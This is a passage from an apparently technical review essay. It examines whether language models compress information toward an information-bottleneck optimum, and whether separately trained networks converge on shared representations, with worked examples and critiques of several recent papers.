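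1. Scale every arrow to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Draw 100 reference directions at random.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between each arrow and each reference direction.
4. Turn an arrow's 100 cosines into probabilities proportional to exp(cosine/ε), so that nearby reference directions get most of the probability.
5. Average the probabilities over all tokens in the sample and compute the entropy of the result, H(T).
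6. Do the same for each input label x separately, for example for every occurrence of the word "cat", to get H(T|X=x).
7. Subtract the average of H(T|X=x), weighted by the frequency of each label, from H(T).

The difference is I(X;T). Using target labels in the last two steps gives I(T;Y). Conklin and colleagues divide both values by log₂ 100 (6.64 bits) so that they range from 0 to 1, and average them over all layers.

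Suppose there are four reference directions and two equally common tokens, "cat" and "dog". The vectors for "cat" have average probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 across these directions, and those for "dog" have 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. Each distribution has an entropy of 1.357 bits. Their average is 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which has an entropy of 1.722 bits. I(X;T) is the difference, 0.365 bits, or 0.18 when divided by log₂ 4.

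The constant ε has to be smaller for wider layers, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. With 5,120 neurons, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.014. Conklin and colleagues set ε to roughly 1/√(2d ln n) for d neurons and n reference directions, which here is 0.0046. A reference direction whose cosine is 0.014 higher than another's then gets about 21 times the probability. Without this adjustment, wider layers would look more evenly spread just because they are wider.

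The estimate is the exact mutual information between the label and one reference direction drawn at random with these probabilities. It can't exceed the information the activations contain about the label, and could be far below it. Like binning, it measures how activations cluster rather than how much information is lost. Nikolaou and colleagues nearly ruled out information loss for the last token of a prompt.

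### Short word sequences in place of the full context

In a language model, X should be all the text up to the current token. But most long contexts occur only once in a sample, leaving no repeats to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore label each position by the current token alone, or by the last two, three or four tokens (bigrams, trigrams and quadgrams). The model still reads the full context, up to 512 tokens, to produce the activations.

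They label the target with the same number of following tokens. They include tokens beyond the next one because later positions can use the activations at the current position, so errors in predicting later tokens also shape those activations during training. Most of their measurements use 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web text. The estimates for single tokens, bigrams and trigrams begin to settle by about 5,000 samples, but many quadgrams are too rare for reliable estimates.

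Conklin and colleagues then compute an optimality ratio:

optimality = I(T;Y) / I(X;T)

They take the line I(X;T) = I(T;Y) as the bound, so a ratio of 1 means that a model lies on it.

### The path of training

The developers of OLMo2 released checkpoints, copies of the weights from intermediate stages of training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, I(T;Y) rose during a short first phase. I(X;T) then fell slowly for most of pre-training, and the model moved towards the line. The second phase began as the prediction error started to level off, as in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's account. With single tokens as labels, I(T;Y) held steady during the second phase, but with trigrams and quadgrams it fell along with I(X;T). The two phases also appeared with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and on two other collections of text.

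OLMo2 32B followed a similar path. The version with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model can compress only if it has enough parameters for the complexity of its data. SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, also did not approach the line.

The Pythia models show the opposite effect of size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Both trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo2 1B. Conklin and colleagues infer that the larger Pythia model was undertrained and that the smaller one had less data to compress. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Even if it is right, the second premise would hold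 only for models with a suitable balance of size and data.

With single-token labels, the estimate of I(X;T) can also fall because the model has added context, even if it has discarded nothing. For example, if training makes the activations for "bank" depend more on whether the text is about rivers or money, they spread out and reveal less about the word itself. Longer labels capture some of this context, but not information from more than four tokens back.

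### Finished models and their test scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared fully trained open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. With trigram labels, models from six families cluster near the line and, they write, approach the same point on it. With single-token labels, the models are further apart, and the highest I(X;T) is 0.15, or about 1 bit.

For 47 of these models, they compared the single-token measurements with average performance on six benchmarks, which test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. The rank correlations were:

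| Measurement | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| I(T;Y) | 0.08 |
| Optimality, I(T;Y)/I(X;T) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

The correlation between I(T;Y) and performance is not statistically significant. The ratio of the two quantities predicts performance better than either one alone, which fits the idea that good models keep little information that doesn't help prediction. The measurements used general web text, so they did not depend on the benchmark questions.

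But a rank correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. The 47 models are also not independent cases, because models in the same family share data and design. Conklin and colleagues took the number of parameters into account, but newer models may differ from older ones in many other ways, such as the quality of their training data. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether compression improves performance or whether better training produces both.

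Preference information, the strongest predictor of performance, is not part of the bottleneck objective for next-token prediction. To measure it, Conklin and colleagues used prompts with two answers, one that raters had preferred and one they had rejected, and estimated how much the activations reveal about which answer was preferred. The preferred answers are often more relevant or accurate, so this may partly measure whether a model can recognize a good answer. On the benchmark for following instructions, preference information correlated with performance at 0.39, while optimality had almost no correlation (0.07).

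### Whether the line is a valid bound

The line is the limit that the data processing inequality sets on I(T;Y), and Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that it is looser than the true information curve. They tried to compute the true curve with the iterative algorithm, but the algorithm began to fail for vocabularies over 50,000 tokens. They therefore assumed that the curve follows the line until T holds all the information X has about Y.

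That is correct when the input determines the target, but otherwise the curve can lie well below the line. In the example with an annotator who mislabels one picture in ten, every optimal representation that keeps any information has a ratio between 0.53 and 0.64, and the coarsest ones have the highest ratios. An optimal representation may therefore have a ratio well below 1, and a higher ratio may only mean that a representation is coarser.

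On the assumed line, the corner is optimal for any β above 1, as it is when the input determines the labels. Conklin and colleagues put the corner at 0.7 for the largest vocabulary they could handle, but no model exceeded 0.15 with single-token labels. If both figures are on the same scale, the models would be optimal only at β = 1, where a representation that keeps no information about the input is just as good. The true curve might bend early enough to make the models optimal at a larger β, but nobody has computed it.

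Shortening X causes a more basic problem, because the inequality requires that T depend on the target only through X. This holds if X is the whole preceding text, but not if X is one token and T also depends on earlier tokens. Suppose a text is either "cats often meow" or "dogs often bark", with equal probability. At the second word, the current token is always "often", so T holds no information about it. But if T encodes the first word, it holds 1 bit about the third, 1 bit more than the supposed bound allows. Bigram labels would fix this example, but language has dependencies that span far more than four tokens.

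The line is therefore not a valid bound for these measurements. With the target held fixed, shortening X lowers the measured I(X;T), which moves a model towards the line or past it. Some models cross it with quadgram labels. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to noise from rare quadgrams, but the crossing could also be real.

Conklin and colleagues found that models come closer to the line as the labels grow longer, and suggest that this is because the preceding and following text become increasingly alike. But longer labels also bias the estimator toward the same result. If every sequence in the sample occurred only once, each input label and each target label would match a single position. Both conditional entropies would then be averages over the same individual vectors, so I(X;T) and I(T;Y) would be equal, and their ratio would be exactly 1 even for a network with random weights. Real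 samples contain repeated trigrams and quadgrams, but the fewer repeats they contain, the less a ratio near 1 reveals about training.

None of this explains how the estimates for OLMo2 7B changed during training, because the text and labels were the same at every checkpoint. The model's activations must have changed in a way that brought the two estimates closer together. The results are better evidence for that change than for the claim that the model ends training near an optimum.

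### One point and different compressions

Models can approach the same point even if each "compresses differently", as the paper's abstract puts it, because a point in the information plane records only two totals. The information about a bigram, for example, is the sum of two parts:

I(T; last two tokens) = I(T; current token) + I(T; previous token | current token)

Two models can have the same I(X;T) with bigram labels but different values with single-token labels. For example, one model's total of 0.3 might consist of 0.2 for the current token and 0.1 for the previous one, while another's consists of 0.1 and 0.2. Conklin and colleagues found that, across the 47 models, those with better benchmark performance had a smaller share of their information about the current token and a larger share about its context. OLMo2 1B likewise had more token information and less contextual information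 than the larger versions.

The models lie in a small region of the plane rather than at exactly the same point, since their optimality must vary for it to correlate with performance. The region looks smallest with long labels, where the estimates for any network tend towards the line. Models with different vocabularies also divide text into different tokens, so their X and Y differ slightly.

Further training can move the optimum. Conklin's essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, written to accompany the paper, describes post-training on human preferences as changing the target Y from the next token to the response that people prefer. The comparison includes finished models with and without this training. Conklin and colleagues found that it often increased preference information but barely changed I(X;T).

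### Compression by layer

Averaging over layers hides large differences between them. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured matrix-based entropy. They took the activations for all the tokens of a prompt, computed the share pᵢ of their total squared length along each of their main directions, and then computed the entropy of these shares, Σ pᵢ log(1/pᵢ). Four equal shares give 2 bits, while shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent give 0.24 bits.

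In Pythia models, this entropy dropped in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. The dip was deeper in larger models, up to the 1 billion parameters tested, and it deepened during training. BERT, which reads a text in both directions at once, had no such dip. Among five image models, only the one trained to predict image patches in sequence had one. Skean and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict in sequence creates an information bottleneck in the middle layers. Those layers also gave better results than the final layer on most of 32 tasks, such as grouping and classifying texts.

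However, most of the valley comes from a single token. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the activations for the token marking the start of a text become thousands of times larger in the middle layers. If a text has 512 tokens and the first arrow is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that arrow accounts for 99.9 per cent of the total squared length. The entropy is then close to zero, however varied the other 511 arrows are. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the part of the first layer's computation that enlarges this token in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

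This is a clear case of measured compression that doesn't require information loss. But it can't explain the OLMo2 results, because the soft-entropy estimator scales every vector to length 1 and so treats the first token like any other. The layers with the lowest entropy also don't always have the best representations. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms the entropy valley but reports that layers separate texts cleanly by meaning only after the entropy has started to rise again.

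Other measurements show information growing with depth. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.2 1B, the activations at a given token hold more information in deeper layers. *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) estimates that information about the next token peaks in intermediate layers. These increases do not violate the data processing inequality, which applies only to the activations for all tokens together. A single token's activations can take in information from earlier tokens at every layer. A language model can therefore gather context at one position while compressing the information already there.

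### Counting dimensions

Some researchers measure compression by intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe where a layer's activations lie. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls with depth, peaking at about 19 to 22 in all six models tested, although their layers have between 768 and 2,048 neurons. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds values of 5 to 38 regardless of model size, and lower values in the final layer of Llama models that perform better than in that of weaker ones. The similarity across models might suggest a common optimum.

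The measured dimension of a model's representations depends heavily on the sample of text. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had the higher dimension in ordinary text, but prepositions had the higher dimension when the sample contained 25 different words of each kind and 400 examples of each word.

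The reversal happens because the estimate comes from distances to nearby points. When the sample has few distinct words, a point's neighbours are all occurrences of the same word, so the estimate describes how that word varies with context. As the number of distinct words grows, the neighbours start to include other words, and the estimate describes the vocabulary instead. In a sample of 10,000 nouns with 128 neighbours per point, the switch starts at about 78 distinct nouns. Models tested on similar text could therefore have similar dimensions partly because of the text. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that common estimators do not track the true dimension at all. It also reports that activations in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models grow longer with depth, which spreads them out in space.

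### More than two phases

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied some of the same OLMo2 and Pythia checkpoints as Conklin and colleagues. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions along which the activations for different texts vary. They found three phases rather than two. Effective rank collapsed at the very start, then grew two- to threefold, and then fell. The later stages of OLMo2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression.

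Li and colleagues report these phases even in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, whereas Conklin and colleagues found that small models struggle to compress. The two groups also disagree about the larger Pythia models, which compress by one measure and keep expanding by the other. In a separate experiment on OLMo2 1B, however, Li and colleagues found that longer pre-training went with a higher effective rank, so that model's failure to compress may not be an artifact of one estimator. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) also describes three stages, with a sudden late rise in dimension in two very small Pythia models as their accuracy fell. No simple rule about model size fits all these results.

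Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a simple linear model, which suggests that they have a cause other than optimization towards the information bottleneck. The model learns common classes first. When it later learns to separate the rare ones, gradient descent mostly enlarges directions that are already large, so variation becomes concentrated in those directions and the effective rank falls. The fall occurred only when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes, and both conditions hold for language models. In this example, measured compression accompanies a gain in information about the target, because the model is learning new distinctions.

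Smaller directions can still matter when the effective rank is low. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten largest directions in Pythia 1B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 84 to 23 per cent. When they removed those ten and kept all the others, accuracy was 85 per cent.

After pre-training, whether the effective rank rises or falls depends on the training method. In a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, training on example answers and on human preferences raised it, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it. Reinforcement learning improved results when the model had 16 attempts at each mathematics problem but worsened them when it had 256, perhaps because the model's answers had become less varied.

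*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* reports that switching between phases of memorization and compression during training halved GPT-2's matrix-based entropy, a measure of compression, and lowered its prediction loss by 4.8 per cent. It should be hard to improve both if ordinary pre-training already reached the optimum. Matrix-based entropy is not I(X;T), but the result suggests that standard training leaves room for improvement.

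### Categories in models and people

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared the compression in language models with human categories. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychology experiments. For more than 40 models, they sorted the items' representations into clusters and scored each grouping C by

I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their cluster)

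Fewer and larger clusters lower the first term, and tighter clusters lower the second. For eight items, two clusters of four keep 1 bit of information about an item's identity, while four clusters of two keep 2 bits. The score resembles the bottleneck objective but has no target Y, so it rewards grouping similar representations whether or not the differences between them matter for prediction.

The models' clusters matched human categories much better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, contextual representations reached about 0.55 at their best layer. The clusters also had better scores than the human categories, which Shani and colleagues interpret as more efficient compression at the expense of meaning. Part of this advantage arises because the clustering algorithm searches for groups with the smallest spread, which is the second term of the score, while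 people form categories for other purposes.

The evidence that models miss detail within categories is more convincing. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In most models, the similarity between an item and its category name correlated below 0.2 with human ratings of typicality, although BERT reached 0.38. The layers that best separated the categories matched human ratings less closely than the input layer did, as one would expect if those layers had drawn the members of each category together.

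Unlike the optimality ratio of Conklin and colleagues, this score did not correlate with performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The two results are compatible because this score measures how tightly a model's representations of single words cluster, while the ratio compares information about preceding and following text. Shani and colleagues also followed an earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through 57 checkpoints. Its agreement with human categories rose quickly to about 0.45 over the first 100,000 steps. It improved slowly over the next 400,000, while the layer with the best agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd.

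## The evidence that separately trained networks share representations

Two language models can lie near the same point in the information plane and still arrange their inputs differently. Researchers therefore have to compare the arrangements directly, and the result depends heavily on how they measure similarity.

### Two similarity measures

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, takes every pair of inputs into account. For each network, one subtracts each neuron's average activation and then fills in a table whose entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their activations. The entry is large when both inputs produce strong activations in the same direction. The table has one row and one column per input, so networks of different widths give tables of the same size. If K and L are the two tables,

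CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. It stays the same if the neurons are reordered, or if the activations are rotated, shifted in the same way for every input, or rescaled overall. Other linear transformations, such as stretching one neuron's activations more than another's, can change it.

The other measure counts shared nearest neighbours. For each input, one finds the k inputs with the closest activations in each network. The score is the fraction of these neighbours that the two networks share, averaged over all inputs. With k = 10, an image with three shared neighbours scores 0.3. Unrelated networks score k/(n−1) on average for n inputs, or about 0.01 for 1,024 inputs. If closeness means ordinary distance, the score is unaffected by all the changes that don't affect CKA, and by any others that leave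 each input's neighbours the same.

Suppose a single neuron gives two cats activations of 1 and 2, two dogs 9 and 10, and two birds 17 and 18. In a second network, the dogs have 1 and 2, the cats 9 and 10, and the birds 17 and 18. Each animal's nearest neighbour is the other member of its species in both networks, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is perfect, but CKA is only 0.25. An invertible recoding never changes mutual information, but it can change both of these scores. The two cat-and-dog networks introduced earlier are invertible recodings of each other, yet they share no nearest neighbours and have a CKA of 0.06.

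### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different data, objectives and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Earlier researchers had joined the first layers of one image network to the last layers of another through a simple connecting layer, and the combined network still performed well. Huh and colleagues asked whether networks' representations become more similar as models improve, and whether this similarity extends from images to text.

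They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs, measuring how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours two models had in common. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more similar to one another than weak models were. The sample was less varied than its size suggests, because 49 of the models had the same architecture and type of training objective, and differed mainly in their training images.

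"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models by giving photographs from Wikipedia to the first and their captions to the second. It checked whether photographs that are neighbours in the vision model have captions that are neighbours in the language model, and reported the best score over all pairs of layers. Language models that predicted text better were more similar to vision models. More detailed captions also raised the similarity, as one would expect if short captions leave out much of what the image shows.

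The highest score in this comparison was about 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours in the language model. Chance would give only 0.1 of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. They chose the neighbour measure after CKA showed only a very weak trend, arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things may not matter.

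They suggest three causes:

- **Many tasks.** Each task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for all of them.
- **Larger capacity.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, even if its architecture differs from that of other large networks.
- **A bias towards simple solutions.** Large networks can fit the same data in many ways, but training tends to find the simple ones.

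They do not invoke the information bottleneck. Their closest remark is that when two kinds of input carry different information, the mutual information between them limits how similar the representations can become. They also prove a result for an idealized world in which every observation fully determines the event behind it. Certain networks that learn to recognize which observations occur together would then represent a and b so that their inner product equals, up to a constant,

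log [p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))]

The average of pointwise mutual information over co-occurring observations is their mutual information. The underlying events determine the pointwise values, so image and text networks would learn the same inner products between representations. This argument does not include a penalty for keeping information about the input.

### Corrections for width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can appear more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. The similarity score CKA rises with the ratio of neurons to inputs. On 1,024 inputs, two layers of independent random activations have a CKA of about 0.5 if each layer has 1,024 neurons, and about 0.8 if each has 4,096. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best score over all pairs is higher by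 chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network so that they no longer matched those of the other, and recalculated the best score many times. They then found the threshold τ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, and replaced the original score s with

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or with zero if s is below τ. If the raw score is 0.6 and the threshold 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2.

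Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the original experiment. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they report no systematic rise with model size. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no similarity after correction, so the models agreed on which inputs were close but not on how close they were. They therefore propose that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, a claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

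Networks may also share relations other than neighbourhoods. You et al., who found that networks agree more on relations than on distances, compared a global skeleton of links between inputs. Two networks can therefore have a low CKA and still share large-scale structure, provided that the structure consists of relations rather than distances.

### Translation between embedding spaces

The similarities between text models seem to extend beyond a few nearest neighbours. An embedding model turns a passage into one list of numbers, its embedding, for uses such as search. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from one model into those of another without training the translator on any passage embedded by both models.

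They trained each translator on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other. Training rewarded it for meeting three main conditions:

- A second network could not distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
- Translating an embedding into the other space and back returned the original.
- Translation preserved the inner products between passages.

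They then tested the translator on new passages, with 8,192 candidates at a time. When the two models were built on different base networks, the correct candidate was the closest to the translated embedding in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. Without translation, the matches were no better than chance. Three of the five text models shared a base network, BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly even without a translator.

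The clouds of embeddings must therefore have similar enough shapes for the translator to work out which parts correspond. But on medical records, which differ greatly from the training text, the translator's accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, it ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. They limit their hypothesis to networks with the same kind of input and the same objective, which makes it much narrower than that of Huh and colleagues.

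### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) investigated which features image networks share. They gave 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 models and measured how similar each model's activations were for every pair of photographs. They then split each model's similarities into 50 dimensions and gave every photograph a value of zero or more on each. Photographs of animals might have high values on one dimension, and photographs of red objects on another. They matched the dimensions of every two models one to one and calculated a universality score for each dimension by averaging its agreement with its counterparts. The score is corrected for chance, so that 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

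The highest score among the 8,100 dimensions was 0.54, and the median was 0.22. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed at about 0.84, which is the practical upper limit for these scores. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the agreement depends on training.

The most universal dimensions usually corresponded to kinds of object. Human raters found a shared concept in 80 per cent of them, sometimes together with a shared appearance. The raters could not interpret 4 per cent of these dimensions, compared with 78 per cent of the least universal ones. However, universal dimensions contributed no more than the others to a model's overall similarities, which means that much of each model's structure is specific to that model.

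Mahner and colleagues then looked for model properties that might explain universality. Neither the number of parameters (a correlation of 0.08) nor accuracy on ImageNet photographs (−0.04) predicted a model's average score. Among 64 models trained on the same classification task, architecture had no significant effect. Six models trained on a larger set of ImageNet photographs scored about the same as six trained on a smaller set. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality.

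This conclusion is weaker for training objectives. Some comparisons involved only nine or ten models and found large differences that were not statistically significant, so they can't rule out an effect. The task clearly mattered among 25 networks that had the same architecture and images but different tasks. Networks trained to recognize objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and a network trained to remove noise from images had the fewest. Training data can also matter if they are narrow enough. A network trained only on faces scored about half as high as similar networks trained on varied objects.

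Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques (r = 0.74) and people's judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out (r = 0.76). This suggests that the shared features reflect something about the objects or the task of recognizing them, although people chose both the photographs and most of the training tasks.

### A theorem about shared representations

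In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) set out conditions under which separately trained networks must learn the same representation. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of related inputs. In the version they analyse, one term in the loss brings the two representations in each pair together, and another stops the network from giving every input the same representation.

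The theorem applies to any number of networks, each with its own kind of input, such as images or text. It assumes that:

- The world has a finite number of states, and each observation determines the state behind it.
- The training pairs for every kind of input link the same states equally often.
- Each network reaches the lowest possible loss on the full distribution of data.
- The solution with the lowest loss is unique except for rotations.

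Here rotations include reflections. Let gₘ(z) be the observation that network m receives when the world is in state z, and fₘ its encoder. Then

fₘ(gₘ(z)) = Qₘ h(z)

where h is the same for all the networks and Qₘ is a rotation. The proof rewrites each network's loss in terms of states instead of pixels or words. All the networks then have the same problem to solve, so they have the same solution.

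The argument for shared representations depends mostly on the training objective having a unique solution. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for JEPAs whose k outputs must be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Such a network learns the k features of the state that correlate most strongly between the two members of a pair. The solution is unique up to rotation if the k-th correlation is strictly higher than the (k+1)-th.

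For example, suppose there are four equally likely states: a cat or a dog, either standing or lying. The second member of a pair shows the same state 50 per cent of the time, differs only in posture 30 per cent, only in species 15 per cent, and in both 5 per cent. The species therefore matches in 80 per cent of pairs, a correlation of 0.6, and the posture matches in 65 per cent, a correlation of 0.3. A network with one output learns the species, whether its inputs are pictures or sentences. If species and posture changed equally often, their correlations would be equal, and one network might learn the species while another learned the posture.

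Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects to Balestriero and LeCun's description of their ideal pairs as two observations of one scene. If each observation determines the state, both members of such a pair have the same state. Every feature then has a correlation of 1, so one network could encode only species and another only posture, and both would have the lowest possible loss. Li proves that the solution is then not unique unless the network has enough outputs to represent every feature of the state. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem remains true because its formal version also allows pairs that link different, related states, but it does not cover the simplest reading of "two observations of one scene".

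### Paired views in practice

The pairs also matter because real observations include details that vary independently of the scene, such as a caption's wording or a photograph's angle. Balestriero and LeCun distinguish good views, such as two people's independent captions of one photograph, which share mainly the scene, from bad views, such as one caption with different words hidden. Bad views also share their wording, so a network can match them by representing the wording, which no image network can learn from pixels. If a network with k outputs devotes only a fraction ρ of its representation to the scene, the squared error after the best rotation is at least 2k(1 − ρ). Li accepts this result but points out that a low minimum error does not guarantee similarity.

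Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction resembles training on bad views, because it links the start of a text to its continuation, which shares the author's style. Their proof establishes only a similarity of mathematical form, so they tested the prediction by training text networks on the same data with different objectives. They used texts attached to as many as 940 million web images, but the text networks never saw the images. They then counted the ten nearest neighbours shared with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, on the Wikipedia photographs and captions from the 2024 study:

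| Text model | Training samples | Shared neighbours with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good views, 109 million parameters | 21.6 million | 0.109 |
| Good views, 109 million parameters | 900 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction, 109 million parameters | 900 million | 0.111 |
| Bad views, 109 million parameters | 900 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Not comparable | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | Not comparable | 0.151 |

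Training with good views produced almost the same similarity as next-token prediction with 42 times fewer samples. Each good-view sample includes three texts, so it used 14 times less text. These factors are only approximate, because Balestriero and LeCun tuned the training settings only for good views and did not test the next-token model earlier in training, when it may already have reached the same score. However, good views also had an advantage when the training runs were the same length: a smaller pair of networks trained on 21.6 million samples each scored 0.108 with good views and 0.071 with next-token prediction.

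The comparison with the much larger language models is less fair. Two of the three texts for each image came from a captioning model that was given the image. When Balestriero and LeCun used only the original web text and a paraphrase made without the image, similarity fell from 0.107 to 0.060 in a smaller experiment. Good views therefore carried some visual information into the text. The next-token and bad-view networks in the table trained on the same captions, so the comparison with them is more reliable.

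Smaller experiments also suggest that the choice of training pairs matters. On a collection of photographs with five human captions each, training on good views gave a score of 0.232, compared with 0.132 for bad views and 0.122 for next-token prediction. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph in sequence raised its score only to 0.132, so most of the gain from good views did not come from the information that the captions belong together. With videos, image and text networks were most similar when the image network was trained on different frames of a clip and the text network on different captions. But DINOv2, which learned from pairs of crops of the same photograph, was more similar to an image network trained on crops than to one trained on frames. Networks became more alike when their training pairs were of the same kind, even if those pairs were bad views.

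Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of these experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly. A caption does not determine everything in a photograph, and most of their image networks learned from crops. Li accepts the experiments as evidence about which views work better, but not as evidence that networks converge up to a rotation.

### Firm results and open disputes

The best-supported result is that trained networks share more nearest neighbours than chance would produce, both among vision models and between vision and language models. The shuffling test rules out width and the choice of layers as explanations. The agreement is partial, since even the best text model in the table shares fewer than two neighbours in ten with DINOv2.

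Researchers disagree about how much global geometry networks share. Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that the amount grows with ability, but networks could still share some. Balestriero and LeCun used a version of CKA that corrects for its bias in small samples and obtained 0.42 between Qwen2.5-72B and DINOv2, and 0.51 with good views. The successful translations between text models also suggest that networks with similar training share more than neighbourhoods.

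The role of scale is unsettled too. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. Mahner and colleagues found no such link in vision models, but they measured similarity by shared dimensions and performance by accuracy on a single dataset. Huh and colleagues instead counted success on many tasks and included some very weak models. Both results could be correct if similarity rises as networks become competent and then levels off.

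The claim that networks converge on a model of reality has met more basic objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings are similar but argues that they cannot be converging on the probability distribution of events in the world, because that distribution is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that measures based on correlation cannot distinguish a representation of a thing from a representation of something that merely occurs with it. Two networks might respond similarly to photographs of cows because both represent cows, or because both represent the grass in the background.

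## Whether the information bottleneck explains shared representations

An input has some of the same nearest neighbours in different trained networks, as measured by distances between activations. The information bottleneck deals only with how much information the activations carry. To connect the two, the explanation needs its fourth premise, that networks at the same point in the information plane have the same representation.

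### Equal information with different neighbours

Suppose two networks each classify inputs into four equally common classes, using a single neuron whose activations for the four classes are equally spaced. From lowest to highest activation, the classes are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 in the first network and 1, 3, 2, 4 in the second. In both networks, the activation identifies the class and carries no other information about the input, so I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are both 2 bits. But the nearest neighbour of class 1 is class 2 in the first network and class 3 in the second, and the CKA between the two representations is 0.64.

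Unlike the two cat-and-dog networks, these two networks keep only what the target requires. Both are therefore optimal for every β above 1, as are networks that use any of the other 22 possible orders. So the premise is false if having the same representation means having the same neighbours. It holds here only in the weak sense that each representation is a relabelling of the other. A defender of the explanation needs a further assumption that makes distances matter.

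Noise inside the network is one candidate. If a network adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its activations, and the activations for two inputs are a distance d apart before the noise is added, the KL divergence between their representations is d²/(2σ² ln 2) bits. Invertible recoding never changes a KL divergence. So if two networks have the same σ and one encoder is an invertible recoding of the other, the distance between any two inputs' activations must be the same in both networks. With σ = 0.5 and intervals of 1, the divergence between kinds 1 and 2 is 2.9 bits in the first network and 11.5 bits in the second, so the two encoders are no longer recodings of each other.

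They still tie because each network confuses the same number of pairs of kinds. The tie breaks only if some confusions matter less than others for predicting the target. If the target is only whether the kind is in the group {1, 2} or {3, 4}, confusing 1 with 2 loses no information about the target, and the order 1, 2, 3, 4 is better. The premise can thus hold for networks with noise of a fixed size and a target with a unique best encoder. Most trained networks have no such noise when in use, so the analyst would have to choose σ.

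### Limits on what a later layer can decode

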